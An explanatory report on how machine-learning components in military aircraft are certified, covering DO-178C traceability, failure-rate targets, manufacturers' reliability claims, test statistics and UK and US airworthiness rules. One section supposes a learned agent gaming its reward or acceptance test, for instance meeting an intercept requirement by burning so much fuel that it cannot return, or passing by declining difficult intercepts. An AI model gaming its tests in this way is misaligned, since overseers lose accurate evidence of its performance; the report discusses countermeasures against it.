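# Engineering assurance for machine-learning systems in military aircraft

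## What a learned component changes in an aircraft that must be approved

A learned component is a part of an aircraft's software made by machine learning. Engineers choose a mathematical form with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and a training procedure changes the weights until the program does well on a set of examples or in a simulator, so no one writes out the rules the program follows. Programmers wrote most of the other software on board, from the fuel gauge to the autopilot, line by line, and the procedures for approving aircraft developed around software of that kind.

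Approval depends on assurance, which is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system will do what is required of it without doing anything prohibited. Airworthiness is narrower. It is an aircraft's fitness to fly safely within its approved limits, as judged by a responsible authority. An airworthy aircraft can still perform its mission badly, and a learned component can affect both airworthiness and mission performance.

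Learned components in military aircraft differ in how directly they control the aircraft. Some recognise targets, turning camera or radar data into a label such as "truck" or "fighter". Some fuse sensor data, merging radar, infrared and radio readings into a single estimate of what is nearby. Others choose manoeuvres, or plan missions by working out which aircraft should go where and in what order. A learned component that chooses actions to reach a goal is called an agent. Engineers often train agents by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which actions that lead to reward become more likely. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), written by a working group from Airbus, Thales, the French defence procurement agency and other bodies, lists similar uses expected in civil aviation: perception, detecting malfunctions and advising the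 pilot on how to conduct the flight.

Some learned components are already flying. According to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*, AI systems now routinely fly mock dogfights between fighters within visual range, and combat at longer range is the next step. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, November 2026) reported that Shield AI's software had flown several uncrewed jets in formation and carried out air-combat tactics beyond visual range. The jets belong to the Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, through which the US Air Force wants to send uncrewed aircraft out alongside its fighters.

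Such an aircraft has two kinds of software. Flight autonomy keeps it flying safely by holding speed and height and staying within the airframe's limits. Mission autonomy decides what the aircraft does on its mission. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) describes a test in which a fighter pilot gave broad orders to an uncrewed YFQ-44A, whose onboard software interpreted them and flew the manoeuvres. Mission autonomy converts an order into headings and turns, while flight autonomy moves the control surfaces so that the aircraft makes each turn without stalling. Either may contain learned components or consist entirely of hand-written code.

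Different companies may supply the flight software and the mission autonomy. Mobility Engineering's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* reports that the aircraft makers Anduril and General Atomics integrate both kinds, while Collins Aerospace and Shield AI provide the mission autonomy. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* calls this "software sold separately". The two are harder to separate in flight than in the contracts, because a mission autonomy command to turn hard at 200 feet can destroy the aircraft unless something on the flight side blocks it.

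### The normal route to approval

Civil aviation has the most thoroughly documented method of approving aircraft software, and military authorities borrow from it. Rushby (2011) explained in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* that authorities approve software only as part of a complete aircraft or engine. This rule already fits poorly with software sold separately. The U.S. Air Force, in *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*, reported putting one government-owned software architecture on several makers' aircraft, and a program that is safe in one aircraft may be dangerous in another.

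Engineers first list the aircraft's functions and grade what would happen if each one stopped or misbehaved. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, gives the grades for large civil airplanes. A minor failure condition slightly increases the crew's workload. A hazardous one may kill a small number of people other than the crew, or leave the crew too overloaded to do its tasks reliably. A catastrophic one kills several people, usually with the loss of the airplane. The grade determines how rigorously the makers must develop the software behind the function.

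The usual guideline for that development is DO-178C, which industry and regulators wrote together through the American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart. The first version dates from 1982 and the current one from 2011. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA, quotes the guideline's stated purpose, which is to produce software that performs its intended function "with a level of confidence in safety" that meets airworthiness requirements. DO-178C has five levels, A to E, and each has a number of objectives, such as writing plans, holding reviews and running tests. The objective counts below come from Rapita Systems, a supplier of software-testing tools, and the probabilities come from the FAA.

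| Worst effect of a failure | Probability allowed for the failure of the aircraft function, per flight hour | Software level | Objectives | Objectives that need a check independent of the developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | about 1 in a billion | A | 71 | 33 |
| Hazardous | about 1 in 10 million | B | 69 | 21 |
| Major | about 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 | 8 |
| Minor | about 1 in 1,000 (no calculation needed) | D | 26 | 5 |
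| No safety effect | no limit | E | 0 | 0 |

Traceability connects these objectives. For example, a hypothetical requirement might be that a horn shall sound when the aircraft is below 500 feet, slower than 180 knots and without its landing gear down. A programmer implements this as one line of code with three conditions. DO-178C requires the requirement to be linked to the lines that implement it, those lines to their test cases, and the test cases to their results, as *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) describes. Four tests cover the horn's logic. In one, all three conditions hold and the horn must sound; in each of the others, a single condition fails and the horn must stay silent. Every line of code must also be traceable back to a requirement.

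At level A, engineers must derive tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code's logic those tests exercise. Rushby points out that, besides making testing thorough, this rule forces people to write detailed requirements, because vague ones cannot yield tests that reach every branch of the program. It also reveals code that the tests never reach, which may do something nobody asked for.

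### One in a billion, and what it measures

The figure for catastrophic failure conditions is easy to misread. It limits how often the aircraft may end up in a given dangerous state, such as total loss of pitch control, whatever combination of faults leads there. It goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. Britain's civil aviation authority took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours, attributed a tenth of them to aircraft systems, and assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions to share what was left:

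10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The FAA treats the result as an aid to engineering judgement, will accept a calculated value up to about three times higher, and states that the number is neither a goal nor an expectation for accident rates. The rule separately forbids any single failure from causing a catastrophe, however favourable the calculation. The definition does not fit uncrewed aircraft well, because the loss of one may kill nobody. Armed forces set their own loss-rate targets.

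Nobody tests software against this figure, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Code also does not wear out as a pump does; the same fault under the same conditions produces the same failure. Where exhaustive testing is impossible, the FAA accepts disciplined development instead, and expects more discipline where a failure would do more harm. The makers of a level A program have therefore met 71 objectives, but they have not certified a failure rate of one in a billion.

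Rushby calls this a conundrum because, when a function must fail less often, developers are only asked for more evidence that the program is correct. One answer, which Rushby takes from earlier researchers, is that the extra work makes it more likely that the program has no dangerous faults. That is plausible, but "correct" here means that the program meets its requirements, and the requirements may be wrong. Holloway and Graydon wrote out the argument implicit in DO-178C and found that it ultimately relies on a separate safety process and on the system requirements. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a flight-control function repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to one faulty sensor. The software was doing what its requirements specified. The whole method depends on requirements that people can read and dispute.

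### Where a trained network breaks the chain

*Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a function that finds the runway in a camera image. Developers cannot write this requirement like the one for the horn, because no text covers all the ways the runway can look. It may be wet or dry, lit from behind or half hidden by rain, and the camera has biases of its own. Instead, the developers collect a very large number of images, mark the runway in each one and train a neural network on them.

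The resulting code is short. It multiplies the image's brightness values by weights, adds up the products, typically sets negative sums to zero, and passes the results to another layer that does the same. It has no branch for rain and no line about runways, and with different weights it might detect tanks or tumours instead. An engineer could trace each line to a requirement such as "multiply these two tables of numbers", test it to level A, exercise all of its logic with a handful of images, and still not know whether the system can detect a runway.

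The network's behavior depends on its weights. Durand and colleagues note that there are often millions of them, that different images use different subsets, and that they are not derived from physics or requirements. DO-178C already covers data that affect how a program behaves. According to an FAA guide to the changes in DO-178C, the requirements should specify the structure of such data and, where applicable, the value of each element. A developer could comply to the letter by specifying every weight, for example that weight number 48,211 shall equal −0.0317. But no reviewer could judge whether that requirement was right, or say what the aircraft would do differently if the value were −0.0400.

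In practice, the images act as the specification. Vidot and colleagues describe this as a bet that experience in the data will fill the gaps in the written requirements. The assurance work shifts to describing the operating domain, which is the stated range of conditions in which the learned component is approved for use, and to showing that the images represent it. A mislabelled image amounts to a wrong requirement. If no image shows snow, a requirement is missing, and inspecting the code will not reveal the omission. Training can also produce unintended behaviour. For example, a network trained only on images of coastal airfields may have learned to rely on the shoreline.

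Randomness is a smaller part of the problem than people sometimes suppose. Delseny and colleagues call learning algorithms fundamentally stochastic, which is a fair description of training, because chance influences the resulting weights. Once engineers freeze the weights, a network of this kind gives the same answer to the same image every time, though that answer may be wrong.

Even a good detector will miss some runways, so it cannot be judged simply correct or incorrect, as software usually is. Engineers can estimate its error rate, however, and Durand and colleagues propose basing approval on that rate. Their illustrative analysis classifies a missed runway as a major failure and allows it on no more than one in 10,000 approaches, while conventional software around the network bounds and monitors its output. Civil regulators are working on methods for such components, but an error rate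 measured on test images means little unless those images resemble what the aircraft will encounter.

Vidot and colleagues, Durand and colleagues, and Delseny and colleagues all cover only the easier case, in which a network learns from examples labelled with the right answer (supervised learning) and stops learning before it flies. An agent that learned to dogfight by reinforcement learning had no right answers to copy. The reward that engineers chose and the simulator in which it practised serve as its specification. A reviewer who asks why it rolled left at a certain moment has no requirement or labelled example to consult.

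### Two meanings of "commercial practice"

When people compare military AI with commercial practice, they can mean two different things by "commercial practice". One is how companies test and release ordinary AI products. A firm with a new image classifier typically measures it on examples held back from training, tries it on some users, decides for itself whether the results are good enough, and fixes faults after release. Laws restrict some uses, but usually no outside authority examines the software before release.

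The other is the certification of civil aircraft. *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, distinguishes it from practice in most industries by its documented requirements, its tests of what happens when equipment fails or sensor data degrade, and its tracing of every function to a requirement. Cars fall somewhere in between. Delseny and colleagues explain that a new car model must conform to national and international rules, but no authority certifies its individual equipment, and manufacturers adopt further industrial standards voluntarily.

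A military standard can be stricter than commercial software practice but less strict than civil aviation certification. A drone maker that documents its operating domain, uses outside testers and records every training run does more than many software firms. But no civil authority would let the same system fly passengers if the maker could not trace the drone's behaviour to requirements, or if it accepted the loss of, say, one aircraft per 100,000 flight hours.

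Civil authorities seldom approve military aircraft, however. The Chicago Convention of 1944, the treaty behind international civil aviation, does not apply to them, and states largely leave their armed forces to regulate themselves. In the United States, the Air Force, Navy and Army each judge the airworthiness of their own aircraft. Britain has a Military Aviation Authority inside its Ministry of Defence. Defence ministries publish their own guidance, such as the American *Software Systems Safety Engineering Handbook*, and adopt civil standards where these suit them.

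The military has good reasons to approve its own aircraft. They carry weapons and fly in ways that civil rules were not written for, and a commander in wartime may rightly accept a risk that an airline could not. But the institution that decides whether an aircraft is safe enough also needs it, often by a certain date. Civil oversight is not wholly external either. Rushby describes how the FAA leaves much of the checking to approved engineers employed by the manufacturers, although the FAA itself is not the customer.

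In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, which is an assurance case that covers only safety. An assurance case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in stated conditions. Rushby notes that an independent review found the Nimrod's safety case worthless. In response, Britain created the Military Aviation Authority in 2010, separate from the commands that fly the aircraft but still within the ministry that buys them.

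## What manufacturers promise, and how to turn it into requirements

The companies that sell AI for military aircraft describe it in similar words. Most are primes, companies that hold the main government contract for a weapon or aircraft and answer for their suppliers' work. Craig Woolston, a vice president of Northrop Grumman, spoke of "intelligent, adaptable, and trustworthy aircraft" in Breaking Defense's *Project Talon Portfolio puts mission autonomy at the center of future CCA* (2026), an interview that Northrop sponsored. Baylor (2026), in *No Small Task*, called Lockheed Martin's AI "responsible, reliable and ready". The official British word is "dependable", as in the title of the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024).

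People often credit the industry with a stronger claim, that military AI must meet a higher standard than commercial AI. Northrop Grumman's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, an undated web page with no named author, is vaguer. It follows a remark about high stakes with "our standards for ethics and security are even higher", which compares the standards with the stakes and does not mention commercial AI. Thales' *The artificial intelligence on which the critical systems that we develop are based has to be a trusted AI* comes closer. It argues that an inaccurate step counter on a phone hardly matters, but that for systems that get aircraft safely on and off the ground "the standard is entirely different", and a supplier has to prove that its AI deserves trust. Computer Weekly's *Thales: Trust in AI for critical systems needs to be engineered* reports that Thales' chief scientist,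 Marko Erman, drew a similar contrast between critical systems and music recommendations.

The higher standard is therefore best treated as a common demand, which buyers make too. In The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, a former AI chief of the US agency that analyses satellite imagery wrote that an invented legal citation is a nuisance in business but that the same kind of error kills in combat. All these comparisons are with consumer or office software, and none of the speakers claims to surpass certified civil avionics.

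The military version does not necessarily contain a better model, either. John Clark, a senior vice president of Lockheed, told an industry forum that reliability is paramount in defence, but that the company works with the leading commercial AI firms and does not try to compete with them (Aerospace America, *Company Focused on Applying Existing AI Solutions at Scale*). If the same model can run in an office and in a military system, any extra dependability has to come from the work done around it. *Trusted AI for the Integrated Force*, a 2026 Thales white paper aimed at the British government, calls that work an "AI Harness", which includes data of known origin, monitoring, operator training and control over updates.

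### Values, processes and evidence

A company can publish its principles, its engineering practices, or its test results. Only the test results help an outsider judge whether a system is good enough, and companies publish them least often.

BAE Systems' recent statements are almost entirely about values. Henstock (2026), in *Pioneering AI in defence*, wrote that AI is useful only if operators believe it will "behave predictably under pressure", and recommended testing models against deliberate attacks and recording where every dataset comes from. Tse (2026), in *Purposeful AI matters now more than ever*, asked for AI that is "explainable, governed, secure, and resilient". Neither gave a figure or described a test in an aircraft, which may be partly because both work in BAE's digital business. Airbus (2026) likewise announced an ambition when it signed a partnership with the AI company Mistral.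 It wants "ethical and trustworthy AI" in everything from design to on-board functions. Northrop includes designing and testing "for accuracy" in its five principles but does not say how accurate a system must be.

Lockheed has said more about process. According to Lockheed Martin's *Product Lifecycle, AI & Innovation*, the company aims to put every new AI project through one internal platform for training and maintaining models, and an ethics committee oversees the work. DiBona and Merrifield (2025), in *A Systems Approach for Governable & Sustainable AI*, presented OMEGA, a Lockheed tool that checks during a mission whether a model's performance and surroundings still match its training, validation and requirements. In their example, a target recogniser labels two images, each with a confidence of 0.85. A separate check of brightness and similar properties scores the "health" of one image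 at 0.95 and the other at 0.35, and the low score warns the operator to disregard the second label. The idea is sound and specific, but DiBona and Merrifield gave no measurements of how often it catches a wrong label.

Thales also describes a process, and one of its researchers draws a bold conclusion from it. In Thales' *Building Trustworthy AI for Critical Systems*, Fateh Kaakai says that passengers can board an aircraft with AI inside because a framework "guarantees the safe integration of AI". Lockheed Martin's *At the Forefront of AI Technology* uses the same verb for processes that make its AI "transparent, fair, and secure". A company can guarantee that its engineers will follow a procedure, but whether the aircraft is then safe depends on what the procedure turns up. Others in the industry are more cautious:

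- Woolston listed certifying AI-driven systems "for safety and reliability" among the problems that the industry still has to solve.
- Matthieu Gallas of Airbus said that authorities will have to move from certifying predictable, hard-coded systems to a statistical approach, according to IO+'s *How Airbus is building Europe's autonomous defense shield* (2026).
- Andrew van Timmeren of the drone maker Anduril said that assessors rate the airworthiness risk of nearly all uncrewed aircraft as high, and will go on doing so until someone writes suitable criteria. Aerospace America's *Global Panel Addresses Tough Questions as Collaborative AI-Enabled Aircraft Programs Advance* reported the remark.

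The published evidence consists mostly of press releases about flight tests. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) and *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) concern agents on the X-62A, a research jet based on the F-16. Zawya's *Lockheed Martin applying AI to enhance F-35 combat identification system* gives the company's account of a model that identifies emitters, which are sources of radar or radio signals. Saab (2025) and the German software company Helsing (2025) announced that Helsing's agent Centaur had flown a Gripen E fighter. In the table below, a test point is one planned condition or manoeuvre with its own measure of success.

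| Test | What the companies published | What they left out |
|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin, intercepting a live jet (X-62A) | 27 intercepts in eight flights | Number of attempts; definition of a successful intercept |
| Lockheed Martin, evading a simulated missile (X-62A) | More than 100 test points | How many of them the agent passed |
| Lockheed Martin, identifying emitters (F-35) | Engineers taught the model a new emitter within minutes, on the ground | Accuracy; number of false identifications |
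| Saab and Helsing, air combat beyond visual range (Gripen E) | Three flights, with a safety pilot; "human-level capabilities" | Any measured comparison with human pilots |

These tests show that learned components can do the tasks at least some of the time. Lockheed claims that its agent works "reliably", but nobody can calculate its success rate without the number of attempts. Northrop cites more than half a million autonomous flight hours, but Woolston's examples are the Global Hawk and Triton surveillance drones. Those hours are good evidence about flight autonomy on long patrols but very weak evidence about a learned agent in combat. Janes (2026) counted eight test flights for Northrop's newer mission software by April 2026, the last of which included in-flight swaps between three suppliers' programs.

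By contrast, Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® AI and Autonomy* credits an automatic system that pulls fighters up before they hit the ground with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. That system uses conventional software, and the figure counts outcomes in service, which an air force can compare with its accident records. The figure doesn't show how often the system pulled up unnecessarily.

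Secrecy explains part of the gap. Lockheed's intercept agent used classified infrared data, and Thales' *Advanced technologies* mentions classified training data. An enemy could use a table showing when a classifier fails to recognise a particular radar to decide how to operate that radar, and could roughly estimate a sensor's range from the distance at which an intercept begins. This worry is realistic, since a Georgetown University report cited in Defense News' *Lockheed debuts AI on F-35 fighter jet to identify targets* (2026) warns that some adversaries are adept at deception and at manipulating data. The air force that paid for a test may also control what the company can publish.

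So measurements may exist even when no figures are public. But the case for secrecy is weaker for some figures than for others. An enemy would probably learn little from hearing whether 27 successful intercepts came from 27 attempts or 40. A reviewer with a security clearance can still examine evidence that the public cannot see.

### Turning the three words into measurements

"Dependable" covers at least three measurable properties. One is the rate of dangerous failures, which could kill someone or destroy the aircraft. A single success rate would not distinguish an agent that loses its target from one that turns into the path of its wingman, so the requirement should set a separate limit for dangerous failures, per flight hour or per use.

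Availability is the share of occasions on which the function works when the crew needs it, and designers can give up some of it to reduce errors. Suppose a detector mislabels 40 images in 1,000, and a monitor like OMEGA discards the 200 worst images, including 30 of the mislabeled ones. The error rate falls from 4% to 1.25% (10 errors in 800), but the detector now gives no answer for a fifth of the images. A manufacturer that quotes only the error rate leaves out this loss of availability.

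The remaining property is defined behaviour when sensors fail. Lockheed says its AI tools are "designed to perform under pressure". An engineer would make that checkable by listing the pressures, such as a blinded camera, jammed navigation or a lost radio link, and writing down what the aircraft must do in each case. For example, the aircraft might hold its course if the infrared sensor loses the target for two seconds, then break away and alert the pilot after five. Thales' white paper similarly recommends that the British military ask for known failure modes, gradual rather than sudden loss of performance, and clear indications of confidence.

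Companies use "adaptable" for two abilities. Sometimes they mean that the software copes with a new situation in flight. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin's Ethos for Seamless, Cross-Platform Autonomy in Future Battlespaces* (2026) reported Lockheed's view that its software's responses to unfamiliar situations can carry over, almost unchanged, between aircraft as different as an uncrewed helicopter and a jet drone. At other times they mean that engineers can change the software quickly, as in the F-35 test. In *Why we need AI within Defence*, Airbus promises "real-time adaptation", which could mean either.

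Testing how software copes with unfamiliar conditions requires a list of the conditions it was trained on. The maker supplies that list, and the testers choose conditions outside it but inside the range for which the buyer wants approval, such as a faster target, a different aircraft type or a noisier sensor. The requirement then limits how far performance may drop. Saab's tests partly followed this approach. According to Army Recognition's *Saab tests AI-controlled Gripen E fighter jet against human pilot in first*, the team varied speeds, distances and angles and cut the command link in some runs. However, Centaur may already have met such conditions in training, which included what Helsing calls decades of virtual combat. The Aviationist reported that Lockheed's missile-evasion agent has so far worked with "clean" data and that the company plans to try unfiltered data next.

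The useful measure of update speed is the time from the request for an update until the responsible authority clears the changed aircraft to fly. Retraining the F-35 model took minutes, but that is only one step. A model that has learned to recognise a new radar may become worse at recognising an old one, so the time has to include tests on everything it could identify before.

"Trustworthy" is the hardest term to turn into a requirement, because companies often use it to describe a feeling. In Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026), OJ Sanchez, then head of Lockheed's Skunk Works, said that people must get "comfortable" working with AI and that this takes trust, as it does between humans. But how comfortable pilots are with a system doesn't reliably show how good it is. Thales' *Trustworthy AI* gives a more demanding definition, in which trust rests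 partly on validity, meaning that a system does all of its intended task, and nothing more, under the intended conditions.

Two requirements follow. The maker must show its evidence, including failed attempts and training records, to a reviewer who does not depend on the sale, and let that reviewer run new tests. And operators must rely on the system about as much as its measured reliability warrants. Suppose an identification model is right 95% of the time in clear conditions and 70% of the time under jamming. Pilots who accept nearly every label in both conditions rely on it too much under jamming, and testers can detect this by counting how often pilots accept wrong labels and reject right ones. Craig Martell, Lockheed's chief technology officer, similarly says that people should find out a system's errors and limits before they decide to deploy it, according to UNIAN's *Люди и машины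 будут вместе управлять оружием*, a Russian-language report of a conference talk.

### One promise, rewritten

Lockheed said that its intercept agent can "effectively and reliably close the sensor-to-action loop", meaning that it can turn sensor data into manoeuvres. Here is one way to make such a promise checkable, with invented figures:

> The pilot orders an intercept of a single jet 10 to 40 nautical miles away, flying at 250 to 450 knots in clear air, while the infrared sensor is tracking it. The agent shall bring the aircraft to within two nautical miles behind the target in under four minutes, on at least 95% of attempts. The maker shall demonstrate this in flight with 95% confidence. An independent team shall pick the test conditions at random from these ranges after the maker has frozen the software. The team shall count every order as an attempt, including any the agent declines.

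The two figures of 95% mean different things. One is the success rate that the agent must achieve. The other limits the risk that a worse agent passes by luck: if the true success rate is below 95%, the agent must have less than a 5% chance of passing. With no failures allowed, the testers need the smallest number of attempts, n, for which

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05

and the answer is 59. A test that strict is hard on good agents too. One that truly succeeds 99% of the time would get through 59 attempts without a failure only about 55% of the time. Allowing a failure or two makes the test fairer, but longer. The last column assumes the pace of Lockheed's tests, 27 intercepts in eight flights.

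| Failures allowed | Attempts needed | Chance that a 99% agent passes | Flights needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% | 18 |
| 1 | 93 | 76% | 28 |
| 2 | 124 | 87% | 37 |

The team must choose a row before testing starts. Otherwise the maker can keep asking for more attempts until the results meet the requirement. The missing number of attempts behind Lockheed's 27 intercepts matters too, by the same arithmetic. If there were only 27 attempts, and they were independent and representative, they would support a success rate of at least 89% with 95% confidence. If there were also three failed attempts, that figure would drop to 76%.

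An average success rate can also hide a weakness. An agent that loses every target that appears close to the sun could still succeed on 95% of random attempts, and an enemy who noticed would always attack from that direction. The buyer can ask for a minimum success rate in each of several conditions, but this multiplies the number of flights needed. The Cipher Brief article recommends that evaluators score models against the variables of a particular mission and approve them only for named uses, which would at least keep the list of conditions short.

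The requirement still lacks a limit on dangerous failures. Suppose the agent may fly dangerously close to the target on no more than one intercept in 10,000. Showing this with the same confidence would take about 30,000 attempts without any such approach, or nearly 9,000 flights. No programme will fly that many, so the maker needs other evidence about dangerous failures, from simulation and from safeguards that do not depend on the agent.

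### Where the qualities conflict

Adapting the software quickly makes it harder to show that it is dependable. Strictly speaking, 59 successful intercepts are evidence about one version of the software. If engineers retrain the agent overnight, the new version has no test flights behind it, and a morning is too short for 18 more. Henstock acknowledges this tension between assurance and speed, writing that "agility can never come at the expense of safety" but also that too much process would slow innovation to a crawl. Neither remark settles what to do when an enemy changes its radar the day before the squadron flies. A commander may reasonably prefer a half-tested update to a well-tested model that no longer recognises the threat, provided the commander knows which one is on board.

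Updates also undermine well-placed trust. Pilots who have learned over months where one version fails will expect the next version to fail in the same situations, but it may fail in different ones.

Another conflict is between original and predictable behaviour. Van Timmeren praised agents from an American research programme for finding tactics that humans had not thought of, but also warned that nobody wants an aircraft on approach to an airport to decide for itself to change altitude. An inventive agent is harder for both enemies and wingmen to predict. The practical answer is to set the requirement by phase of flight, requiring fixed procedures near airports and other aircraft and allowing more freedom in a combat area.

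### Meeting the measure and missing the purpose

Some engineers distrust such numbers altogether. Once a measure becomes a target, people work to improve the measure itself, and it becomes much less informative. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Learned agents are especially prone to this problem because they may earn reward in training through tricks their designers did not foresee, and the manufacturer has an incentive to tune the agent to the acceptance test. The intercept requirement does not mention fuel, for example, so an agent could meet it by burning so much that the aircraft cannot get home.

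The objection is a good reason to use more than one number, but not to go back to adjectives such as "ready", which no test result could disprove. Buyers can make gaming harder by pairing measures that trade off against each other, such as success rate with fuel left, or error rate with availability. Counting refusals as failures, as the example does, stops an agent from passing by declining the difficult intercepts. The requirement can also state its purpose beside the number, so that experienced pilots who watch the recordings can reject a passing run if no sensible wingman would fly that way.

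Random test conditions chosen after the software freeze help most, but they become less useful with repeated use. A manufacturer whose agent fails will study the failures, retrain the agent and submit it again, so after a few rounds the hidden test has in effect become training material. The testers then need new conditions, and preferably human opponents who are trying to beat the agent.

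## Which rules set the standard, and whether it is higher

A requirement like the intercept example binds a manufacturer once the buyer puts it in a contract, but the aircraft must also meet rules that the buyer did not write for it. No country has a single rule book for AI in military aircraft. Engineers work with separate documents on AI, safety, airworthiness and weapons from different offices. Some are binding and others are advisory.

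### Britain

JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI, covers defence projects from first concept to disposal. Its examples include reinforcement learning in autonomous systems and software that recognises objects in surveillance images. The public edition, version 1.1, dates from November 2024, and the ministry promised to review the directive at least every two years. It binds the ministry's own staff, who must be as confident in AI they buy as in AI made in-house.

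The ministry concedes in the directive that machine learning often breaks the chain from requirements to code. The project must then demonstrate that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the original requirement. It must also provide:

- an analysis of the hazards that using AI introduces;
- separate sets of data for training, for testing during development and for final verification;
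- demonstrations across the whole operating domain, including its edges, and of safe behaviour outside it;
- after an update, tests of the old behaviour as well as the new;
- monitoring in service, both of performance and of whether conditions still match the operating domain.

The directive sets no pass marks. Projects choose their own performance targets and demonstrate them with a level of confidence that matches the risk, so the project would have to justify both 95% figures in the intercept example. In the directive, "must" marks an obligation and "should" a recommendation. A project must test across the operating domain, but the directive only recommends supplying evidence, such as coverage figures, that the tests were sufficient. A careful buyer would make that evidence a contractual obligation.

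Each major organisation in the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who ensures that its AI projects have proper assurance. The organisation's board must also send an annual statement, backed by auditable evidence, to the ministry's second permanent secretary, one of its most senior civil servants. Who approves a project depends on its ethical risk rating, which covers physical harm as well as problems such as bias. The organisation can approve minor and moderate risks. Major risks go to a defence-wide body, while severe and critical ones go to the second permanent secretary or, in exceptional cases, to ministers.

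That rating describes the risk that remains when all safeguards are in place and working as intended. A project could therefore rate a dogfighting agent's risk as moderate because a monitor will override its dangerous commands. It would then avoid senior approval even though no one had yet shown that the monitor works. Reviewers should examine the evidence for the safeguards before they accept the rating.

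The ministry describes the directive as an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are unfinished. Projects that cannot comply must assess and manage the extra risk. The risk assessment toolkit in Part 2 is not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a web page produced with the ministry's research laboratory, but the Defence AI Centre published a practitioner's handbook in 2026. Whittaker's *AI and Defence*, a law firm's summary, describes the handbook's templates for "model cards", which briefly record a model's purpose, performance and limitations, and "system cards", which do the same for the system around it. PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow identified eight areas of difficulty in applying JSP 936, including how much evidence is enough. They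 consider the directive a reasonable foundation that still lacks methods.

The safety standard, Def Stan 00-056 (often written 00-56), is older and firmer. It dates from 1991, and the Ministry of Defence enforces it through contracts, as the consultant Kritzinger explains. The current text, Issue 8, is *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023). It requires contractors to produce a safety case, and supports the ministry's duty to make risks to life tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable". Under British law, that phrase means the people responsible must adopt any further safeguard available unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. If the risk is intolerable, they must reduce it whatever the cost.

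Contractors must also look for counter-evidence, meaning signs that the system may not meet its safety requirements. This search is valuable for an agent because its designers expect some surprising behaviour, and the contractor has to decide whether each surprise was an acceptable manoeuvre or a sign of danger. Where machine learning makes it impossible to trace a safety requirement into the software, the contractor must supply another argument that the requirement is met. The standard covers only risk to life, so an agent that loses every practice dogfight could still meet it if it endangers no one.

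For aircraft, the Military Aviation Authority's rules add an Air System Safety Case, which draws on the contractor's safety assessments. The contractor must leave the decision on whether the remaining risk is acceptable to an aviation duty holder (usually a senior officer personally accountable for the flying) or an accountable manager in the equivalent post.

### The United States

American engineers start from MIL-HDBK-516, a handbook of airworthiness criteria for crewed and uncrewed aircraft. The Air Force published edition D on 29 May 2026, according to the consultancy Dayton Aerospace in *USAF Publishes MIL-HDBK-516D, Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (2026). Each criterion now consists of a standard and a method of compliance, which lists the examinations, analyses, demonstrations and tests needed before flight testing and those needed before operations.

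Dayton Aerospace's *Preparing for MIL-HDBK-516D* (2025), written a year before edition D was published, predicted that new contracts would use edition D and existing ones would stay on edition C. Two similar aircraft may therefore face different criteria for years. The paper also predicted that each standard would contain one measurable quantity and that most criteria about the manufacturer's internal processes would disappear. Measurable standards remove much ambiguity, but they only partly suit learned components. Tests cannot confirm a limit on very rare failures, so if a criterion sets such a limit and drops the process requirements, engineers need another argument that the limit is met.

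The Department of Defense's handbook *Airworthiness Certification Criteria* is guidance that nobody may cite as a requirement, according to a catalogue entry for edition C. Its criteria take effect when the responsible official selects the ones that apply to a particular aircraft. In the Air Force, according to a USAF airworthiness bulletin, the same official defines the standards, approves that selection, decides whether the aircraft complies and issues the certificate. An aircraft that fails a criterion may still fly if engineers assess the resulting hazard and someone with the right authority accepts the risk.

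MIL-STD-882 supplies the method for grading such hazards. The Department of Defense's airworthiness directive cites edition E, from 2012, which combines severity and probability as follows:

| Probability over the life of one item (example figures) | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: at least 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable: 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
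| Occasional: 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote: 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable: below 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

"Catastrophic" here includes very large financial losses as well as deaths, so the destruction of an expensive drone can count even if nobody is hurt. A programme manager may accept medium and low risks. Serious risks go to the executive who oversees a group of programmes, and high risks go to the service's top acquisition official. If engineers expect a fault to destroy one in 2,000 aircraft over their working lives, the hazard is remote but catastrophic. That makes it a serious risk, which the programme manager cannot accept alone.

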